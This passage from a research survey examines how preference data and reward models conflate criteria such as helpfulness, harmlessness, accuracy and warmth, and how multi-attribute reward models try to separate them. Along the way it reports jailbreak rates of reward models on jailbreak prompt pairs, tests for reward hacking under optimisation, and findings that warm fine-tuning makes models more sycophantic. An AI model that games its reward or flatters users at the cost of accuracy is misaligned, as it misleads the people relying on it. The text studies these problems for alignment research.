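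Bai and colleagues suggest that the models may in effect classify the prompt and then apply the matching criterion. This is possible because the two halves of the data have very different prompts. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) found that less than 1% of prompts overlap and that no pair appears with opposite labels. The data doesn't record the criterion, but a reward model can usually infer it from the prompt.

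Siththaranjan and colleagues had this problem when they first trained on the original labels. Their reward models scored responses to harmful prompts on harmlessness and responses to ordinary prompts on helpfulness. To keep the prompt from revealing the criterion, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset using the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the crowdworkers, its labels matched theirs 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with them.

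They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, as a reward model. They tested it on 187 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each prompt had one safe reply and one harmful reply, taken from the ChatGPT and Claude of the time. The jailbreak rate is the share of these pairs in which the harmful reply scored higher. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of held-out helpfulness comparisons in which the reward model agreed with the human annotator.

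| Labels used for training | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on harmlessness labels almost never preferred the harmful reply, but it judged helpfulness no better than chance. The model trained on the pooled labels kept most of the helpfulness-trained model's accuracy on helpfulness, and its jailbreak rate was about midway between those of the other two models.

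Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that training one reward model on competing objectives is one cause of jailbreaks. Their experiment supports this for data in which the prompt doesn't reveal the criterion, a situation they had to create themselves. They report no jailbreak rate for the original labels, so we can't tell from the 25.1% how much pooling hurts on HH-RLHF as Anthropic collected it. An annotator who weighed both criteria in every comparison might also have favoured some of the harmful replies, but the experiment had no such comparison group. The researchers also tested only the reward models, not a chatbot trained with them.

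### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning for cases where nobody recorded the criterion behind each label. (If somebody did, a developer can train separate reward models.) The reward model predicts a probability distribution of scores for each response. A wide distribution suggests that the response does well in some hidden contexts and badly in others. The width isn't meant to represent uncertainty from too little data, and can remain even with unlimited data.

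One version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response. The probability that response $a$ beats response $b$ is then

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The other version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores.

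To measure how much hidden context affects a whole dataset, they calculate the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the average scores of responses:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu]+\mathrm{E}[\sigma^2]}.$$

The mean-and-variance version had an $r^2$ of 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on both together. The categorical version had 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both versions, $r^2$ was lower on the mixed labels, as it should be. But 0.53 was the value for mixed labels in one version and for harmlessness labels alone in the other, so a developer can't conclude much from a single value without a comparison.

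The developer can also use the distributions to make the reward more cautious, by taking the score at the 1st percentile instead of the mean. This penalises responses that might be very bad in some context. In one case, a jailbreak prompt asked for a Wikipedia article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. The article had a higher mean score than a refusal but a wider distribution, so the refusal scored higher at the low end.

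| Reward model trained on both kinds of labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, using the low end | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best variant cut jailbreaks from 47 of the 187 pairs to 25, a rate of 13.4%, but was two points less accurate on helpfulness than the standard model. Predicting distributions did not help by itself. Both versions had higher jailbreak rates than the standard model until they scored responses by the low end of the predicted distribution instead of its mean.

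The method also has a theoretical weakness, because its formula treats the scores of $a$ and $b$ as independent draws even though an annotator applies the same criterion to both responses. For the three answers in the first example, two very different sets of distributions fit the labels almost perfectly. In one, the harmful answer has a wide distribution and the other two have very narrow ones. In the other, only the refusal has a wide distribution. Ranked by low end, the partial answer comes first in both sets, but the harmful answer comes last in one and second in the other. The labels on these answers aren't enough to determine which set is right.

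Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep the scores of different responses linked by training several complete reward functions. For each pair, the share of functions that prefer one response has to match the share of annotators who prefer it. They designed this method for annotators who disagree, and it needs labels from several annotators for each pair. They also warn that infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same shares. The individual reward functions therefore needn't match real groups of people, and there is no reason to expect them to match criteria such as safety and warmth.

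### What if the reward model knows the criterion?

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the same relabelled data in 2025 to test whether giving reward models the criterion behind each label solves the problem. They trained the models on features from Llama 3 8B and varied how often the criterion matched the type of prompt, from always, as in the original HH-RLHF, to half the time.

When the criterion always matched the kind of prompt in training, accuracy on mismatched cases was only 54–55%, barely better than chance. One such case is judging the harmlessness of a reply to an ordinary request. Training had never applied a criterion to the other kind of prompt, so naming the criterion hardly helped. When the two matched in only half the training cases, accuracy on mismatched cases rose to 60–64%, depending on the model's design.

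The same prompt-dependence that lets an ordinary reward model cope with HH-RLHF makes it hard for the model to learn what each criterion means on its own. Even some overlap helps, as the best design's accuracy on mismatched cases rose from 53.5% with no mismatched labels in training to 61.3% with 20%. The labels for mismatched cases all came from GPT-3.5, and errors in them may lower the measured accuracy, but they can't explain the improvement because the test labels came from the same source throughout.

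## What overall preferences reward, and how far their reasons can be recovered

In most of the examples so far, a researcher decided which criteria the annotators applied. A few datasets show more about how people choose, because they contain both an overall choice between two responses and ratings of those responses on separate criteria.

### What clinicians choose

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons from MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians evaluate language models' answers to medical questions. More than 730 clinicians in over 28 countries picked the better of two answers without knowing which models had written them. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, with negative scores meaning that an answer could mislead or harm. For 5,168 of the comparisons, the same clinician chose between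 the answers and rated both.

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Same score | Chosen answer scored lower | Chosen answer scored higher, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 97% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% | 96% |

In Elhassan and colleagues' study, the clinician chose the safer answer 93% of the time when the harmlessness scores differed. They conclude that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety, stressing that in 46.0% of comparisons the chosen answer was no safer than the rejected one. But 42.0% of all comparisons were ties, and a tie doesn't show that the clinician neglected safety. If two answers about a sprained ankle are both perfectly safe, the clinician has to choose between them for some other reason. Some ties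 may be pairs of equally dangerous answers, but then the clinician had no safe answer to choose.

The 4.0% figure is probably a low estimate of how often clinicians prefer the less safe answer. As with the speech clips, their overall preference may influence their separate ratings, which psychologists call the halo effect. This would make the ratings agree with the choices more often than independent ratings would.

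In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the available safety criteria. To find out what else mattered, Elhassan and colleagues predicted the choices from different groups of features, using logistic regression. They measured the fit with McFadden's pseudo-R²,

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\ell}{\ell_0},$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the fitted model and $\ell_0$ is that of a model with no features, which here amounts to a coin toss. The result is 0 for a model that predicts no better than the coin and 1 for a perfect one.

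| Features | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% |
| Harmlessness and accuracy | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| All features | 0.731 | 83% |

(The last column is the geometric mean, which follows directly from the pseudo-R².)

Elhassan and colleagues interpret this as surface features outweighing safety, but the gap between 0.551 and 0.588 is small, and completeness is hardly a surface feature in medicine. The warm answer to the ibuprofen question was unsafe because it was incomplete. The two groups of features also overlap a great deal. Harmlessness and accuracy add 0.143 to what length, clarity and completeness explain, and those three add 0.180 to what harmlessness and accuracy explain. The remaining 0.408 could belong to either group.

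That overlap matters more for scalar conflation than which group came out ahead. A reward model that tracked only length, clarity and completeness would predict these choices about as well as one that tracked only harmlessness and accuracy. A developer who knew only how well their model predicted similar choices couldn't tell which of the two they had.

The paper's comparisons between whole models are weaker evidence. The models were given different cases, and only some had to interpret electrocardiogram images, a task on which 86.9% of answers failed on accuracy. Elhassan and colleagues contrast the most preferred model, which failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, with a "more conservative model" that failed in 7.2% but was still the second most preferred of the twelve they list. They also report a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the figures in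 their own table give about −0.06, which is almost no relationship.

As a remedy, they propose reversing a label whenever the clinician rated the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then refitting the Bradley–Terry scores. At the rates in the first table, this would reverse at most about 6% of labels. They report that this noticeably reorders the models, but some neighbouring models were so close that a few reversed labels could swap them.

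### A safety scorer that disagrees with UltraFeedback

*Helpful or Safe?*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests whether labels in UltraFeedback favour helpfulness over safety. The raw dataset scores each response on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. A popular "binarized" version keeps only one chosen and one rejected response per prompt. The study re-scored 500 random pairs with three automatic scorers. Two general-purpose reward models matched the binarized labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. A scorer trained to judge safety matched them on only 45.2%, slightly but significantly less than chance (p = 0.033).

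The paper says this is consistent with labels that encode a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety. A simpler explanation is that the labels may lack information about safety, since it isn't one of the four original criteria. Another is that most UltraFeedback prompts are ordinary requests that raise no safety issue. If someone wants help with a spreadsheet formula, both responses are safe, so a safety scorer has to rank them on something unrelated to safety.

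Suppose that the safety scorer effectively chooses at random on such pairs and so agrees with half of their labels. For total agreement to fall to 45.2%, at least 9.6% of all pairs would have to involve a real safety difference, with the label favouring the less safe response every time. It seems more likely that the scorer systematically gives higher scores to some kinds of response to harmless prompts, such as short or cautious ones. With 500 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to just under 50%, so the true rate of agreement may be only very slightly below 50%.

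The result shows that a dataset can track general quality fairly well while containing almost no usable safety signal. Evidence of a trade-off would require pairs in which one response is clearly safer and the other clearly more helpful.

### Confident answers look more accurate

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reduced the halo problem by collecting overall scores and error judgements from different people. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 outputs from 1 to 5 for overall quality, and another checked the same outputs for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and needless refusals. The researchers then predicted the overall scores from the errors using Lasso, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful predictors to zero.

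Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source text lowered it much less. Harmfulness had no measurable effect, but fewer than 1% of the outputs were harmful, so this is weak evidence of how people weigh it.

A low weight for factual errors could mean that people don't care about them or that they don't notice them. A further experiment by Hosking and colleagues suggests that failing to notice them is part of the reason. They told the models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then carefully checked 300 examples per error type themselves and compared the results with the crowdworkers' judgements. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer sounded confident. Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, though this may be because good answers sound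 more assertive.

Criteria can therefore merge before the annotator weighs them against each other, because style changes how accurate a response seems. Asking for a separate accuracy rating doesn't solve this, because style affects that rating too.

Hosking and colleagues also tested for the halo effect directly. They showed crowdworkers responses that a model had written for a different prompt. The mismatch made the responses irrelevant but no less true, and the instructions said to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still marked these responses as less factual and more self-contradictory. The researchers think that better instructions and trained annotators could reduce this effect.

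The models in the study, such as Falcon 40B, are now very old. Current models make fewer obvious mistakes, so the weights from 2023 probably no longer apply. Subtler errors should be even harder for hurried annotators to spot, so a confident tone could mislead them more easily.

### Whether warmth costs accuracy

Merging warmth and accuracy into one score would do little harm if the two always rose and fell together. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested whether making models warmer also makes them less accurate. They had GPT-4o rewrite the responses in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer while keeping the content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations and asked them questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

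On average, the warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. As a control, the researchers also trained models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower.

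*Nature* published the final version in April 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. In it, Ibrahim and colleagues concede that the warm and cold responses may differ in more than warmth, and don't claim that every way of making a model warmer has the same effect.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that much of the damage came from the training conversations themselves. They rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size and added a control the earlier study lacked, a version with the original, unrewritten responses. Three models trained on this version also got worse. On the three question sets both studies used for accuracy (TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA), the models lost 6.3 points on average with the original responses and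 5.9 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues suggest that training on long, casual chats is poor preparation for short factual questions.

The two controls are hard to reconcile. Training on cold rewrites did no harm in one study, but training on the original responses did a lot of harm in the other. One possible reason is that the original responses came from old versions of ChatGPT, and rewriting them with a newer model improves them whatever the tone. If so, the gap between the warm and cold models would still be evidence about the effect of tone, because both were trained on rewritten text. The differences in dataset size and training settings may also matter.

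Shi and colleagues built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that more closely resembled the test questions. Warm training on it did much less harm. A Llama model lost only one point on mathematics and none on TruthfulQA. But on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, warm training lowered all three models' scores by 9 to 23 points. Models did better when the training responses were warm only for emotional topics and direct, firm or professional for others. MASK had just 125 questions here, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the direction was the same for every model.

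Warmth doesn't have to make a model less accurate, then, but a model can become warmer while losing accuracy. After warm training on the chat data, the Llama model's score on a test of counselling answers rose from 3.47 to 4.28, while its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 66% to 60%. A reward that mainly tracked warmth would rise despite the loss of accuracy.

Neither fine-tuning experiment used preference labels or a reward model, so they don't show that annotators push models in this direction. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, only as a hypothesis, that raters may implicitly reward warmth over correctness.

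### Regression on named features

Most preference datasets contain no ratings on individual criteria, so researchers have tried to infer the reasons for the preferences from the text and the labels. The earlier examples of correlated and missing criteria showed that the exact weights may be impossible to recover, but even an approximate account could reveal what a dataset rewards.

The most direct approach is to list some features in advance, have a language model mark which responses show them, and run a regression. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this with 19 features and the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo marked each dialogue for features such as harmlessness, helpfulness, eloquence and refusal. The researchers then explained the scores of an open reward model with the equation

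$$r(t) = \alpha + \sum_k \beta_k f_k(t) + \varepsilon,$$

where $f_k(t)$ is 1 if dialogue $t$ has feature $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, $\alpha$ is a constant for each pair, and $\varepsilon$ is the part that the features don't explain. What comes out is a coefficient $\beta_k$ for every feature, the number of points that it adds to the score when the other features stay the same.

Harmlessness added 2.09 points, on a scale that ran from −8.5 to 6.2. In an earlier version of the reward model, before it was trained on HH-RLHF, harmlessness had subtracted 0.85. Over the same training, the coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. This shift in weight from fluency to harmlessness is evidence against the strongest version of Geng and colleagues' claim, that models trained on holistic labels come to conflate safety with surface fluency. HH-RLHF is a favourable case, though, because part of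 it comes from annotators who had instructions to look for harm.

The coefficients describe the reward model, not the people who labelled the data. After training, the reward model still ranked 26% of the pairs against the human label. GPT-4 Turbo's judgement of helpfulness and harmlessness matched the human label on only 34% of the pairs the reward model got wrong both before and after training, compared with 86% of those it got right both times. Many of the mismatches may therefore be annotator errors, or cases where people and language models understand "helpful" differently.

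A regression can also only measure the effects of features that somebody thought to include. In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) have a language model propose the features. GPT-4o compares each text with five random others and suggests what sets it apart. After removing duplicates and rare features, the method keeps the ones that best help another language model reconstruct the texts. Preference models built on these features were about as accurate and robust as ones built on features written by experts. But the method selects features for how well they describe the responses, whether or not they influenced anyone's preferences. It uses preferences only afterwards, when the preference model assigns the weights.

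### Principles written by a language model

Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model judges responses by a written list of principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) instead derives principles from judgements. A language model is given pairs of responses, labelled to show which was preferred, and proposes rules that might explain the choices, such as "prefer the more concise response". The method groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each rule to the pairs, and the rules that best reproduce the labels form the final list, or constitution.

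The output is much easier to read than a table of coefficients, and nobody has to name the criteria beforehand. But a list of rules leaves out how they combine. If it includes both "prefer the safer response" and "prefer the more empathetic response", it's unclear which one decides the ibuprofen question. Anyone using the constitution must supply a rule for conflicts, perhaps a majority vote or the judgement of another language model, and the same principles can give different labels depending on that rule.

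The language model that proposes the principles may also rationalise the result, because it is given the winner in advance and almost any pair of long responses offers several plausible reasons for the outcome. Testing the principles on the labels removes those that don't generalise, but it can't distinguish a real reason from another property that usually accompanies it. *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) derives the principles through debate to try to draw out competing reasons. That might produce a fuller list of candidates, but they would still be tested on the same labels.

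### Features found by a sparse autoencoder

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for features before using any language model to suggest a reason. They convert both responses in a pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which only about four may be active for each pair. This limit tends to produce features that correspond to something recognisable.

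At this point the features are only numbers. To describe a feature, the researchers show a language model five pairs in which that feature is strong and ask what distinguishes the responses. They then have another model apply the description to new pairs, and drop features whose descriptions fail this check. Finally, they regress the preference labels on each remaining feature separately, controlling for length, to estimate how much it changes a response's chance of winning.

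Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. In data from LMArena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text raised it by 19. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. A developer who pools the two datasets would mix labels that reward refusals with labels that penalize them.

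With only four features active per pair, the features achieved on average 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance. They can also help correct preference data. The researchers reversed up to 1,000 LMArena labels in which people had most clearly favoured an unsafe answer over a refusal. Training on the corrected data raised a reward model's score on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and barely changed its results on other tests.

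However, the method has a serious gap for questions about accuracy. Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions, partly because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. They also embedded the responses without the prompts, after finding that including the prompts didn't improve prediction. So a criterion that matters only for certain prompts may show up as a weak general preference or not at all.

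*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) introduces SARM, a reward model with a sparse autoencoder built into it. The reward is a weighted combination of sparse features, so a developer can see which ones contributed to a particular score. To name a feature, the method collects the texts that activate it and uses GPT-4o to identify what they have in common. One feature, for example, responds to privacy, respect and responsible communication. SARM separates the features that make up a score but can't separate the reasons behind the annotators' labels, so a feature may have its weight because it correlated with what the annotators wanted.

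Feature names can also be interpreted too generously, and a count of relevant features can then make a model's reasons look clearer than they are. *SparseRM* (2025) examines the ten features that its preference model relies on most for TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, and counts four of them as directly related to judging whether a statement is correct. The description "WRONG, untrue remarks" fits well, but another of the four is "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling".

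### Principal components of preference data

Decomposed reward models use an older statistical tool, principal component analysis. For each labelled pair, the method takes the difference between a language model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses,

$$d = \phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l).$$

It then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction $v_k$ defines a reward score, $v_k\cdot\phi(x,y)$. The developer gets many reward models instead of one, and can weight them to fit a particular user from a few examples.

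These directions may not match criteria that people would recognise, and a match is less likely when the criteria are correlated, because the directions must be at right angles. Suppose that responses differ only in truthfulness and instruction-following, that both vary equally, and that the correlation between the differences is 0.63, the figure for the scores in UltraFeedback. The first principal component would then be the sum of the two criteria, accounting for about 82% of the variation, and the second would be their difference. These components could still help predict what a user will choose, since any weighting of the two criteria is also a weighting of their sum and difference. But someone who named the first component "truthfulness" after reading a few examples would overlook that it gives equal weight to instruction-following.

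### When everyone shares a criterion

A criterion shared by all annotators might at least stand out from the rest. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* studies this case in simulated control tasks where users want different things but all strongly object to unsafe behaviour. Since pooled labels in theory preserve unanimous preferences, a single reward model should score all safe behaviour above all unsafe behaviour.

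That doesn't isolate the safety criterion, because the same score also reflects the users' other goals. If one group supplies enough of the data, the reward model ranks everything as that group does. With ten possible courses of action, a share above 90% is always enough, and a smaller share can be enough if the group has strong views about the options in between. With many more possibilities, the theorem guarantees this only for a share close to 100%, so on its own it is not very worrying for language models.

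A simulation shows the effect in a less extreme case. Users who wanted an agent to stay still contributed ten times as much data as users who wanted it to move fast, and both groups wanted it to avoid forbidden areas. The learned reward correctly favoured safe movement, but it also favoured staying still. A developer who reused it as a safety reward for a running task would penalise the agent for running.

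### Why a good predictor may be the wrong reason

In Community Alignment, a dataset in which annotators compare responses written to reflect diverse values, Movva and colleagues found that responses emphasising sustainability had a 34-point lower chance of winning. The annotators were apparently rejecting off-topic advice. When the researchers read the examples, they found that the prompts had little to do with the environment. The result could easily be mistaken for a dislike of environmentalism, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

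Whether a response mentions sustainability predicts these choices well but doesn't explain them well. A reward model that had learned to penalize any mention of sustainability would fit the original data, and so would one that had learned to judge relevance. The two would differ when a user asks for an eco-friendly holiday, because only the first would mark down the advice the user wanted.

Movva and colleagues also compared their features with explanations, not used by the method, that annotators had written for 5,000 choices. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four randomly selected inactive features. The features capture something about people's stated reasons, but a third of the explanations would have matched by chance, and almost 40% matched none of the active features.

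The explanations aren't a perfect standard either. Many are short, and Movva and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people struggle to describe their own reasoning accurately. An annotator swayed by a confident tone would probably believe, and write, that the answer was more accurate.

For some purposes, developers don't need to know the true reason for people's choices. Movva and colleagues note that a model can learn a feature that doesn't cause those choices. A developer can therefore use correlations to predict what a reward model will learn from a dataset, and the LMArena correction shows that correlations can be enough to fix a problem.

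To find out why people chose as they did, researchers need an experiment that changes the feature while keeping the rest of the response as similar as possible, as in a conjoint study. Hosking and colleagues came close to this when they varied how assertive the answers were. For Community Alignment, researchers could add sustainability advice to otherwise identical responses, on some prompts that call for it and some that don't, and ask new annotators to choose between the versions with and without it.

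## Scoring each attribute separately

A developer can collect a separate rating for each criterion and train a reward model to predict those ratings, rather than guess annotators' reasons afterward. The simplest version uses a separate reward model for each criterion. Meta did this for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. A multi-attribute reward model takes less compute to run because it is a single network with a separate output for each criterion on a fixed list.

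### Five ratings per response

Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) shows how much work such ratings take. About 1,000 US annotators rated responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each response, and two more joined if the first three disagreed strongly about helpfulness. A pair of responses therefore took about 34 ratings on average, compared with one choice for a holistic label. Nvidia and its contractor threw out roughly half of the annotations and kept 10,681 pairs.

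Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 for helpfulness and from 0.17 to only 0.43 for coherence. Clearer guidelines probably explain some of the improvement. Some of it also comes from filtering, since the team kept the three annotations that agreed best and then dropped pairs whose helpfulness ratings were still far apart.

To train on such ratings, developers replace the Bradley–Terry loss with ordinary regression. If $f(x,y)$ is the language model's internal representation of a prompt and response, $W$ is a linear layer with one column per attribute, and $s$ is the list of ratings, training minimises the average of

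$$\lVert W^\top f(x,y) - s \rVert^2 .$$

Suppose annotators gave a response 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for warmth, and the model predicts 0.8 and 0.5. The loss is $0.1^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.05$. Overestimating warmth can't offset underestimating accuracy, as it could if the model predicted only a total. The ratings also preserve how much two responses differ, which pairwise labels discard.

The quality of the ratings seems to matter more than their number. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on several datasets and tested it on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs in which one response is known to be better. The model got 88.8% right when trained on HelpSteer2 and 66.1% when trained on the older HelpSteer, which has more responses but only one annotator for each. HelpSteer2's responses also came from stronger models, so careful annotation may not explain the whole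 gap.

### ArmoRM's 19 outputs

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) takes the idea further with ArmoRM, which has 19 outputs trained on eight combined datasets. Five outputs come from HelpSteer, five from UltraFeedback and five from a dataset about code. One is for safety, and the other three are general quality scores. No dataset has ratings for all 19, so the loss skips the missing ones. There are two "helpfulness" outputs because human annotators rated one and GPT-4 rated the other, following different instructions.

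The policy still needs one reward, so ArmoRM mixes the outputs with weights that depend on the prompt. First it corrects each output $r_i$ for length, since most of them rise with verbosity:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is chosen to make the corrected score uncorrelated with verbosity on UltraFeedback. The final reward is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_i g_i(x)\, r_i'(x,y), \qquad g_i(x)\ge 0,\quad \sum_i g_i(x) = 1.$$

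A small network called a gate computes the weights $g_i(x)$ from the prompt alone, so two responses to the same prompt always get the same weights. The gate can give safety a large weight for a question about medicines and a small one for a maths problem.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained the gate with the Bradley–Terry loss on ten sets of pairwise preferences, including HH-RLHF. Although the ratings determine what each output means, the gate learns how much weight to give it from labels that are mostly holistic. All the earlier difficulties of inferring weights from holistic labels therefore apply to the gate.

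Holistic labels also shaped ArmoRM's features, which came from an existing Bradley–Terry reward model and were kept frozen. Its 19 outputs can therefore only separate criteria that those features already distinguish. How well features distinguish criteria seems to vary a lot between reward models. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the frozen features of existing reward models to predict six attributes. Accuracy at telling harmful responses from harmless ones ranged from 54.5% to 90.9%. The results for some other attributes are less informative. For example, five quite different models all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which suggests that their classifiers gave the more common answer every time.

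ArmoRM, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its features and 89.3 for a 340-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2. But ArmoRM was trained on far more data than either, and Wang, Xiong and colleagues report no version with fixed weights, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from separate outputs and how much from the gate.

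### Too few good ratings

Multi-attribute reward models have often ranked responses less accurately than single-score models, which is the main practical objection to them. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the data. Careful human ratings are harder to collect in bulk than comparisons, and ratings by language models are plentiful but often poor.

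Their solution is to train both kinds of output on the same features. With $u$ as the weights of the single-score output, the joint loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(u^\top f(x,y_w)-u^\top f(x,y_l)\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert W^\top f(x,y)-s\rVert^2 ,$$

where the first average runs over preference pairs and the second over rated responses. The two datasets needn't share any prompts. Zhang and colleagues argue that the ratings push the features to register finer differences in quality, while the much larger set of comparisons corrects the features where ratings are scarce. The table gives RewardBench scores, with 50% as the score for guessing. The larger data setting has 400,000 comparisons plus UltraFeedback's ratings, and the smaller has 40,000 comparisons plus HelpSteer2's.

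| Base model and data | Single score, trained alone | Attributes, trained alone | Single score, trained jointly | Attributes, trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, larger | 68.2 | 50.6 | 72.8 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, smaller | 64.2 | 55.8 | 71.0 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, larger | 76.3 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, smaller | 68.5 | 66.0 | 77.8 | 79.9 |

The objection holds for the smaller base model, where the attribute outputs trailed by 8 to 18 points. For Mistral, they matched in one setting and trailed by 2.5 points in the other. Joint training improved both kinds of output in every case.

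Zhang and colleagues tested whether much of the improvement in the attribute outputs came from the extra comparisons. They built the pairs from the existing ratings, so joint training of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model used no new labels. The score still rose from 51.3 to 56.8 on HelpSteer2 and from 50.0 to 56.3 on UltraFeedback. So joint training helps by itself, at least for a model that starts near chance.

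Weighting matters at least as much. The attribute scores in the table are plain averages, and an average of HelpSteer2's five attributes gives verbosity as much weight as correctness. When Zhang and colleagues added a gate like ArmoRM's to the jointly trained Mistral model, using the same data, its score rose from 79.9 to 89.0. Multi-attribute models' reputation for weak ranking may therefore come partly from how people combine their outputs.

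With the gate, the 7-billion-parameter model beat the 70-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model, 89.0 to 88.8. An 8-billion-parameter version matched ArmoRM at 90.4 on the benchmark's four main categories after training on about 20,000 rated responses, compared with ArmoRM's 585,000.

Zhang and colleagues also tested for reward hacking. They either trained policies on prompts unlike the reward model's training data or picked the highest-reward response from up to 405, then scored the results with a separate "gold" reward model. The gold score kept rising as they optimised further against the jointly trained model. Two earlier methods for countering reward hacking each failed one of these tests. But the gold model was itself a single-score model trained on overall preferences, so its score couldn't have shown whether a policy had become less safe in exchange for something annotators like more.

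The single-score output alone did about as well in these tests as the average of both kinds. To explain this, Zhang and colleagues prove that, under joint training, the average attribute score $\bar r$ and the single score $r_s$ satisfy

$$\bar r(x,y) \ge c\, r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

for some constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$, provided that attribute ratings on the whole rise with overall preference. A high single score then guarantees a decent average, as long as $\varepsilon$ is small. It guarantees nothing about any particular attribute. In the earlier example with safety, accuracy and empathy scores, response B has a higher average than response A, 0.67 against 0.60, despite its unsafe passage. Attribute ratings can make a single score more robust without making it any clearer what the score is made of.

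### Does an output measure what its label says?

Researchers already use ArmoRM's outputs by name. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trains small policies on mixtures of two outputs and evaluates them on five, including three not used in training. A higher score on an output called "honesty" shows that a policy has become more honest only if the output measures honesty.

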